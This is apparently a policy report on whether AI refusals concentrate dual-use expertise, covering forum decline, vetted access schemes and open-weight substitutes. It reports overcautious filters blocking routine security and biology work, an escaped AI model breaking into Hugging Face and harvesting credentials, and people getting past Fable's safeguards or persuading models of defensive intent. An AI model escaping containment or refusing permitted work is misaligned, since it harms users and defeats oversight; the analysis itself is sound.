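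If the Polish result holds in dual-use fields, people in approved institutions could lose some of their unaided skill within months, while outsiders who are refused AI help and carry on alone keep practising. Institutions could then have most of a field's capability but not most of its unaided skill.

### Have the forums emptied?

People outside institutions whom an AI refuses to help are worse off than before AI only if the older ways of learning have also declined. The clearest measurements come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. According to its public database, users posted more than 200,000 new questions a month at the peak in 2014, about 109,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. Monthly questions had therefore fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT's release.

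Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less capable. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the quality of posts did not change significantly, so ChatGPT had evidently replaced more than beginners' repetitive questions.

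Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, found that Stack Overflow lost visits and questions, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well, and that newer users were the most likely to leave. Programming communities on Reddit showed no decline over the same period, which ended in March 2023. Burtch and colleagues thought that social ties had protected the Reddit communities, because people went there partly for company, whereas they went to Stack Overflow mainly for answers.

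That difference is encouraging for computer security, where many people learn through contests, conferences and chat groups as well as from written answers. People also still have a reason to ask each other the questions that AI refuses. But they need a forum that experts still visit, and a field draws its next experts from newcomers, who were the first to leave Stack Overflow.

AI may also affect mentoring. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with experienced open-source developers, and that mentors matter more as a result.

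A beginner can still read most of what Stack Overflow's users wrote before 2022, but there are fewer new answers and fewer people willing to respond to an unusual problem. That loss grows as software changes, because an answer about a 2020 program may not help with one released in 2026. Programming therefore at least partly meets the condition under which refusals would leave outsiders worse off than before AI.

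It is less clear that the same has happened in the fields where AI refuses most. Stack Overflow mainly covers ordinary programming, and beginners in virology have always depended more on laboratories than on forums. A more direct test would compare 2020 with 2026 on how often and how quickly people on specialist forums answered questions that assistants refuse, such as how to analyse a particular kind of malware.

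## Reports from experts blocked in their work, and where they turned

Experts who have run into AI refusals at work can describe what they did next, which refusal tests don't measure. The most detailed account comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

### A break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run its code. Over a weekend the agent collected credentials and moved into other groups of servers.

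The company then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the agent had done and in what order, which credentials it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. Staff first sent the material, which was full of real attack commands and exploit code, to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

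Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Soni and Singh of Reuters report that its co-founder, Clement Delangue, went further on social media, saying that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions. They also report that developers hesitate to provide them because intruders in recent attacks had persuaded AI models that they were doing legitimate defensive work.

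The incident is good evidence that a provider's filter can stop legitimate work at a bad moment. But it counts against step 3 of the chain, because Hugging Face found a substitute during the same investigation. Few others could have done so as easily, since Hugging Face's business includes distributing open-weight models and it already had the hardware and staff to run one. A self-employed analyst investigating a break-in for a small client would probably have had neither.

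Hugging Face also had an interest in how the story came across. LRQA, a firm that sells security services, points out that the company owes its existence to the AI industry and benefits from promoting AI for any task. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) observed that the switch to a Chinese model drew even more attention than the attack. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models or say how many requests they had blocked. It also did not say whether it had applied for vetted access, which might have prevented the refusals if approved in advance.

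Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* identifies the attacker in the Hugging Face incident as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment, so the incident shows little about which models criminals can get. Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was attacking it, and many commentators took the incident as proof that attackers are unrestricted while defenders are not.

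The incident's effect on anyone's skill is harder to judge. The staff who set up GLM-5.2 learned something they can use again, but the model did much of the reconstruction that an analyst would once have done line by line. Talos complains that each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand. That delay can be very harmful during an attack, but the manual work also gives the analyst practice, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

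### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and complaints began almost at once. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that in his first tests Fable passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the weaker Opus 4.8. If other users had the same experience, the filter was probably reacting to computer security in general rather than to signs of an attack.

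Biologists faced an even broader filter. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that Fable switched to a weaker model when asked what a prion is. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, and textbooks cover them. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Some people avoided a model without waiting to be refused. A researcher who works on language models trained on genomes wrote, in a remark published with Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, that they "won't even try to talk to Fable". This is the kind of discouragement that step 2 requires, but it concerns one product, and the researcher did not mention giving up genomics.

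Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open AI model Olmo, thought Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and nonprofit staff access without the safeguards. He also wrote that the restrictions had made him more motivated to keep open AI research viable. He added that building research infrastructure is different from having to work for access to the tools of one's trade. A refusal can thus push a capable person towards building an alternative, but few of the people Fable refuses could build a language model.

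Anthropic did not dispute that its filters were too broad, but said that refining the biology filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It responded faster to AI researchers than to biologists, who waited two months. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported a reversal the day after launch, when AI researchers objected to the hidden limits on their work. The difference may reflect AI researchers' influence, but making a restriction visible is also much easier than retraining a filter.

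The filter at first became stricter for security users. A government order took Fable offline in mid-June, after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. When the model returned on July 1, it had a new classifier to block that method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

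On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter by rewriting the rules that define which topics it covers, consulting outside experts and retraining it. In the company's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions got most of the benefit. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

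After the update, Fable passed about 15 biology requests to a weaker model for every 100 it had passed before. A disproportionate share of those 15 must have come from specialists, since the subjects still blocked were the ones they work on. The update made it easier for beginners to learn the basics, which helps a field recruit, but it helped independent virologists much less. Anthropic later opened a verification programme for life scientists.

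Users can lose very little when a weaker model takes over, at least on exam questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable's score on a set of graduate-level science questions as 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 could take over, and 56 per cent when testers counted every handover as a failure, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered questions worth about 37 percentage points.

### Why complaints cannot give a rate

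Outsiders cannot tell from complaints what share of the biologists using Fable have had trouble with its filter, because they do not know how many biologists used the model or how many kept quiet about a refusal. If 300 biologists complained, they would be a tenth of 3,000 users but only 0.1 per cent of 300,000.

Reports from the first days after a launch are further distorted because people deliberately try questions they expect the model to refuse, and the strangest results spread furthest. The prion example shows how broad the filter was, but not how often it interfered with biologists' work.

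The people whose complaints reached the press are also unrepresentative of those the claim is about. Lee works for a large training organisation, Karpathy works for Anthropic, and Hugging Face is a company with its own computing infrastructure. An amateur malware analyst who gives up after a few refusals may never mention it publicly. These reports could therefore overstate how often refusals occur and leave out the people whom refusals affect most.

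These reports are still useful for showing that refusals can block experts' work, and why. Lee's report lists the tasks, and Hugging Face's describes the obstacle and the way around it. A refusal test with invented prompts would not have supplied these details.

### How far behind is the substitute?

Refused users most often mention open-weight models as an alternative. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

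The gap seems to be wider in computer security. The research group Epoch AI (2026) put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch published this in mid-October, a few weeks before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed since. Neither estimate is specific to virology or toxicology.

An approved user gets the newest model with fewer restrictions. A refused user can choose between the weaker hosted model that takes over after a refusal and the best open-weight model, so the loss is the gap between the newest model and the better of those two.

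In June 2026, Fable passed security requests to Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, released the same month, rivalled Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. An analyst who switched from Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2 therefore gave up little and no longer had to get past Anthropic's filters, but was still behind approved users of Anthropic's newest model.

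With a steady six-month lag, outsiders' tools keep improving, only later than insiders'. But if the leading models start improving faster, the gap in ability will grow even though the lag stays at six months.

For some tasks there may be no gap. After the Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards, Anthropic gave the same work to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reported this to show that the breach was minor, but it also means that a defender blocked by the new classifier can get equivalent help with this kind of work elsewhere.

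Skilled users can narrow the gap further with a harness, the software that gives models tools and decides which model does what. *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that a company in Prague used a better harness and a much smaller model to reproduce the few cybersecurity results from Anthropic that outsiders could verify. It also describes another group that matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models.

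Security companies have begun to work this way routinely. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes Aisle, which combines commercial models with open-weight ones it has trained on its own expertise. The company finds flaws in well-defended software at a fraction of the cost of relying on the leading models alone. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) attributes the wider use of multiple models, including self-hosted ones, to refusals.

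Building a harness requires a good understanding of the task, so refusals may lead some experts to learn more. But Aisle already had expertise to train its models on. A newcomer has less expertise to put into a harness and is less able to tell when a cheaper model is wrong.

### What it costs to run one

Talos's warning about scarce hardware and specialists applies to security teams that want to run a model close to the frontier. Two readers of Hugging Face's disclosure discussed what a smaller defender could manage, though neither reported a test. One asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model, could analyse such an attack, or whether that would take a server with eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. The other replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, and does not cost a fortune.

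A rough calculation gives an idea of the sums involved. The memory a model needs for its parameters is:

Memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Users often compress models to four bits per parameter, which lowers their quality somewhat. At that size, Qwen 3.6 27B, with its 27 billion parameters, would need about 13.5 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Four DGX Sparks have 512 gigabytes between them, enough for a model of several hundred billion parameters and its input text. Nvidia launched the machine in 2025 at about $4,000, so four would cost roughly $16,000. A small consultancy could afford that, but most hobbyists could not, and a large model would run slowly on them.

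Renting is cheaper for occasional use. Various companies run open-weight models on their own servers and charge by the amount of text, so a lone researcher can use a strong model without buying hardware. Axios put the running cost of GLM-5.2 at about half that of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. However, the host can add its own filters, and a researcher investigating a client's break-in would be sending confidential material to another company.

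So money is a smaller obstacle for individuals than people in the debate sometimes imply. Not knowing which model to choose, how to set it up or how far to trust it may be a larger one. In a comment under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader said that no university teaches this and asked how the staff had learned it. The reply was that published papers describe the technique.

### When open-weight developers hold back too

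Users who move to an open-weight model depend on a different developer's choices, and those choices are changing. Hugging Face had relied on a Z.ai model in July. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

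Moonshot took another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. A researcher who switched to the new model after being refused still got far more help than the predecessor could give.

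Downloading a model avoids the provider's filter, but the model keeps any refusals or gaps in knowledge from its training. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, for example, refused most of Weidener and colleagues' benign protein-design prompts. Users can often train such refusals away. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, observes that attackers can also train an open-weight model further to make it more useful to them. Missing knowledge is harder to restore than a suppressed answer, because somebody has to collect the material and train the model on it. A company with its own data could do this more easily than an amateur.

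Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so GLM-5.2 will remain available whatever Z.ai does next. Outsiders will have at least that model's help, which is one reason Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, considers the debate about restricting Anthropic's strongest models out of date. But GLM-5.2 will become less useful as software changes and newer models improve. If the leading open-weight developers all held back their best models, the gap between approved and unapproved users would begin to grow.

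Attackers use the same substitutes, along with some that honest researchers cannot. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency considered the attacks faster and cheaper than before, but not new in kind. A researcher who needs to keep clients and a good reputation can use an open model but not a resold account, so refusals leave law-abiding outsiders with fewer options than criminals.

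### Nobody has counted the communities

If refusals are shrinking public expertise, fewer independent people should eventually report software flaws, enter security contests, work in community laboratories or publish without an institutional affiliation. No published study appears to have measured any of these groups before and after a change in what AI systems refuse.

Existing counts are poor substitutes for data on the experts themselves. New entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws rose from about 29,000 in 2023 to about 48,000 in 2025, but the catalogue counts flaws rather than people and does not reliably distinguish self-employed finders from company staff. The figures also end before Anthropic introduced Fable's unusually broad filters.

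AI has also made the number of reports a worse measure of skill. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Anyone counting submissions would have wrongly concluded that the community was thriving. AI that helped too readily led to the closure, which also took away a paid opportunity for outsiders. If the number of independent reporters later falls, closures like this could easily be a bigger cause than refusals.

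Contest results have a similar problem. Organisers can count the teams that enter, but AI agents now solve many of the challenges, so a high score no longer proves that the team could have solved them without AI.

*Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reports the best-known survey of amateur biologists. Of the 305 respondents, only 8 per cent worked exclusively in home laboratories. Most used shared spaces, where they could learn from one another without AI. If that is still true, refusals may matter less to them than to isolated learners, but the survey is too old to serve as a baseline for 2026.

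Authors' affiliations would allow a comparison like the one Dias and colleagues made for anthrax and Ebola research. The comparison would take years to show a trend, because papers appear long after the work begins, and it would miss many independent security researchers, who publish on blogs or in short notices about a flaw.

Because some changes to Fable have exact dates, researchers could compare specialist security forums before and after July 1, when the new classifier arrived, using forums on unaffected subjects as a control. They could do the same for introductory biology after August 7, though virology would be a poor subject because Fable kept blocking it. Such a study might show within weeks whether people asked one another more questions when the AI answered fewer. It would take much longer to see whether newcomers gave up or skills decayed, and by then developers would probably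 have changed their filters several more times.

Anthropic and OpenAI could answer part of the question sooner from their own records, which should show whether accounts that were repeatedly blocked kept asking about the subject, moved to other topics or stopped being used. Neither company appears to have published such figures.

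## Who is admitted to vetted access

Refusals concentrate expertise only if people in approved institutions still get the help that others are refused (step 5 of the chain). If developers give vetted access to anyone with the skill to use it, independent experts lose little more than the time it takes to apply. But if access depends on where applicants work, independent experts can't get it, however skilled they are.

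Under the entry rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, individuals can join only the lowest tier of vetted access in cybersecurity. Neither company appears to offer individuals access to its most capable biology models.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. In June, it announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

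Anthropic chose the new members based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In principle, a volunteer who maintains a widely used program could meet this criterion. But Anthropic described all the new members as organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

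By June the original members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in software. This suggests that members benefited greatly from access, although it does not show how many of the flaws a publicly available model would have found. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such capabilities. If the number were 200,000, Glasswing would have admitted one in a thousand of them.

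### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a programme that blocked fewer requests from vetted security professionals on its Opus and Sonnet models but gave them no access to Mythos. On October 6, 2026, it replaced this single level with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", so approval substantially changes what a security professional can do with the models.

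| Tier | Work it covers | What applicants must show | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Identity, a description of their security work, basic account security | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | An established security team or testing business, stricter security, background checks | Up to 75 per organisation | Two weeks, currently longer |
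| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access does not allow | Up to 25 per organisation | None |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, but does not test their skill. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that Anthropic approved one researcher within three hours under the earlier version of the programme. AppSec Santa guessed from the first approvals that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a particular organisation, such as published research or a firm with customers. If this one observer's impression is right, affiliation can matter even where the rules do not require it.

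Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access, even if they have the credits and certificates that help an organisation qualify. A testing firm can support its application with a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the main public catalogue. A small firm without such a credit or an industry accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with certificates in offensive security.

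A lone researcher might get around this by registering a company and earning a credit in its name, since Anthropic sets no minimum number of staff for firms with such a credit. The company would still need to meet the security requirements, and meeting the listed criteria does not guarantee approval. The software company described at the beginning could not lend its access to the unaffiliated researcher, because it can add only people on the team named in its application. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

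Self-employed people need a second approval to use Defense Access for client work. The first approval covers only their own projects, including bug bounties. For the second, Anthropic asks for the name and title of a company officer. A self-employed malware analyst who investigates break-ins for small businesses may therefore have to set up a company to use the model for that work.

Anthropic decides who gets in, and it reviews applications for Specialized Access jointly with the American government. Its listed grounds for rejecting an organisation include the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants keep any lower tier they qualify for and can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic does not describe a separate appeals process.

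### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI opened its scheme to individuals earlier. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and that OpenAI added further tiers in April.

The organisations OpenAI named that month were mostly large. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 companies, eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for security work, with the first grants going to four specialist companies.

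The scheme is now part of Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red covers more advanced security assessments and gives organisations access to models built for cybersecurity, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says a few may get access to Red as an exception.

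OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Astra for Blue users only if their organisation has Red approval. Two equally skilled analysts in the Blue tier can therefore get different answers from the same model because of where they work. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to the whole Blue tier. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, both analysts would need Red.

To get Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and secure the account with a physical key. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, though some applicants can try again. OpenAI also removed some individual Blue users after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, but did not promise to restore their access.

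Organisations go through a different process, described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An outside company, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides which tiers the business can use. An organisation that thinks OpenAI has misjudged its eligibility can send a correction request to its account team. This is not a formal appeal, but individuals have no equivalent contact. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is easier for a company with many customers to demonstrate.

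OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September. The organisations included some in defence and law enforcement, and Anthropic is more cautious about these kinds of user. OpenAI did not say how many users were individuals, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a total for its Cyber Verification Program.

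Neither company appears to publish approval or refusal rates for any of these schemes. Such figures would be most useful if they separated individuals from organisations and included the reasons for rejection. Even then, a high approval rate would not prove the schemes are open, because people who know they are ineligible do not apply.

### Help for groups without a security team

Some organisations qualify for access but cannot afford to use it. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, starting in the United States. It gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, and aimed for them to use the subsidy within six months. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither funding nor model access.

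These subsidies favour groups with few resources, which is evidence that the largest institutions are not the only ones to benefit. But most recipients are still institutions. A self-employed researcher who does not maintain open-source software has no obvious place on the list.

Other offers protect small organisations without giving them a less restricted model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which security companies and consultancies such as CrowdStrike, IBM and Accenture use OpenAI's cyber models on behalf of their customers, who do not get access themselves. Anthropic (2026) similarly offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

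A small firm may end up much safer this way, but the partner's staff get most of the practice. The firm's employees may learn something from reading a report and fixing the flaws, though less than if they had investigated the system themselves. These services could protect many firms while concentrating expertise in a few companies.

### Restricted models for biology

In biology, users usually need an institutional affiliation to get access. OpenAI's main restricted model, GPT-Rosalind, helps with tasks such as analysing genetic data and planning experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on controlling who can use it. Admission decisions therefore replace many of the refusals an ordinary model would make.

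OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind to American businesses in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions for access: research with a clear public benefit, good governance and safety oversight, and secure control over who uses the model. An amateur could meet the first, but the other two are written for organisations with managers and policies.

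OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and interpreting protocols, while Research includes the more capable GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires a further review. Laboratories at American universities can apply through their principal investigator, the scientist who leads the laboratory, and a student can use the model only as part of an approved group. OpenAI lists no way for individuals to apply.

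Organisations that want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models can apply through a separate scheme. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of affiliation and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Applicants must also have controls against misuse by their own staff and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. An older programme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company.

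Anthropic has moved more slowly. In August 2026 it enrolled the first participants in a life-science programme it was developing with the American government. *Expanding support for scientists* also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but only to laboratories led by a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. These subscriptions did not lift the restrictions on biology. Anthropic's newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, covers both biology and cybersecurity. The company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as available to vetted organisations.

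The benefit to approved biologists is less clear. In OpenAI's own tests at launch, GPT-Rosalind had a modest advantage over the ordinary GPT-5.4, beating it on 6 of 11 kinds of research task. For dual-use work, the larger benefit may be that GPT-Rosalind answers questions an ordinary model refuses. None of these companies appears to have published how many biologists or laboratories it has admitted.

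### Four applicants compared

The table shows the main routes open to people in different positions.

| Applicant | Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme | OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme | Restricted biology models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with no employer | Defense Access only | Blue only, with normal refusals on the newest models | No published route |
| University student | Defense Access alone, or a higher tier through the university | Blue from age 18, or access through the university | Only through an approved laboratory or organisation |
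| Small firm | Defense Access, or Red Team Access with enough proof | Blue or Red, after business checks | Can apply if it does suitable research |
| Researcher abroad | Can apply, but local law may count against an organisation | Depends on the region | OpenAI accepts foreign organisations, but its academic plan is only for American universities |

The most useful comparison for testing step 5 is between the individual and the small firm. Only the firm can apply for help with exploit development, so admission depends on affiliation, although for a tester that may mean little more than having a registered business. An independent virologist has a harder problem, because registering a company does not provide a laboratory, a safety committee or an institutional mission.

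Access for defensive security work has widened considerably since April, when only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. By October an individual with a paid account could apply to use a newer one, though subscribers on the cheapest plan must pay extra for it. If Anthropic keeps extending access at that pace, approved institutions may have only a temporary advantage. But the company could just as easily tighten the rules when it releases a more capable model.

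### When the government closed access to everyone

Vetted users also depend on government decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it also gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both used the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable.

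On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. Export controls normally limit what foreigners can obtain, but this order also cut off Americans. For 19 days, neither approved infrastructure companies nor hobbyists could use the new models, though both could still use Anthropic's older ones.

The order therefore did not concentrate access while it lasted, but access was restored less equally. Fable went back on general sale on July 1, while Anthropic says it restored Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to "a set of US" organisations. A foreign researcher could use Fable again, with its filters, but had to wait for any further expansion before applying for Mythos 5.

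Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses leading models in practice. An executive order from the same month had expressly ruled out licensing and called for a voluntary system in which developers would give officials access to their models before release. Yet OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials were still keeping details of the system secret in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

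This secrecy also affects people who apply to developers. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants for Specialized Access, but an applicant cannot easily find out what standard the government applies when it helps review the application.

### Outside evaluators

A few outside organisations have access for a different purpose, to check the developers and their models. In April OpenAI gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to American and British government institutes so they could test its hacking ability and safeguards. Later in the year both companies gave private evaluators closer access.

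In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

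OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These terms let outsiders with relevant skills see evidence that the public cannot. But the evaluators need a developer's permission for this part of their work, so they are not independent experts in the sense used here. METR is part of both arrangements, so one small group supplies much of the outside scrutiny of two leading companies.

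METR has used its access to publish findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that one of the company's risk reports had understated how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster.

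## Arguments about oversight, defence and the concentration of power

Step 6 of the chain is the claim that when expertise concentrates in institutions, society loses oversight or defence, and power concentrates too. These consequences can occur separately. For example, a country could protect its computer systems very well and still have nobody able to check what its AI companies report. Any loss also needs weighing against the harm that refusals prevent.

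### Why withhold knowledge at all?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. A refusal notice could likewise show a malicious user which topics a developer fears most. Bostrom catalogued such harms but deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of information, so his paper does not establish when an assistant should refuse.

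*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises releasing information in the manner that "maximally disadvantages bad actors versus good ones", which depends on who the bad actors are. A few highly skilled attackers would probably discover an easy fact for themselves, so defenders may as well share it. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may be unable to discover the same fact alone. That reasoning supports refusing elementary help in dangerous fields, but doing so could also reduce the supply of experts, because honest beginners need the same help as unskilled attackers and have no credentials to show.

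In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep hold of their AI systems and offer the public "controlled, arm's length interactions" with them. This was meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading while preserving safe uses. Developers would also have to prevent people from modifying or reverse-engineering the systems, so Shevlane preferred cloud services to software run on users' own computers. Refusals, provider filters and vetted access all fit this design.

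*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) similarly argued that developers should not openly release models, "at least not initially", if the risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. A temporary restriction gives defenders time to prepare and should do little damage to anyone's skill, but one that lasts for years could discourage a whole cohort of newcomers.

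Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave and says that excessive caution has real downsides. Under the constitution, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. It should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to cause harm.

A simple calculation shows why this rule can give opposite results in different fields. Suppose an answer is worth $10 to each of a million honest users, or $10 million in total. If the one malicious user would use it to steal $1 million, the developer should allow the answer. If it would raise the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 10,000, the expected damage is $1 billion, and the developer should block it. But the calculation covers only one answer. No single refusal ends a career or empties a forum, so a developer who reasons this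 way will never count the expertise that the public might lose through thousands of refusals.

### Oversight: who can check an official claim?

The argument about oversight has four premises. Governments and companies make technical claims that serve their own interests. It takes working skill to tell whether those claims are true. Skilled people are less likely to contradict an organisation whose permission they need. And refusals reduce the number of skilled people who don't need permission.

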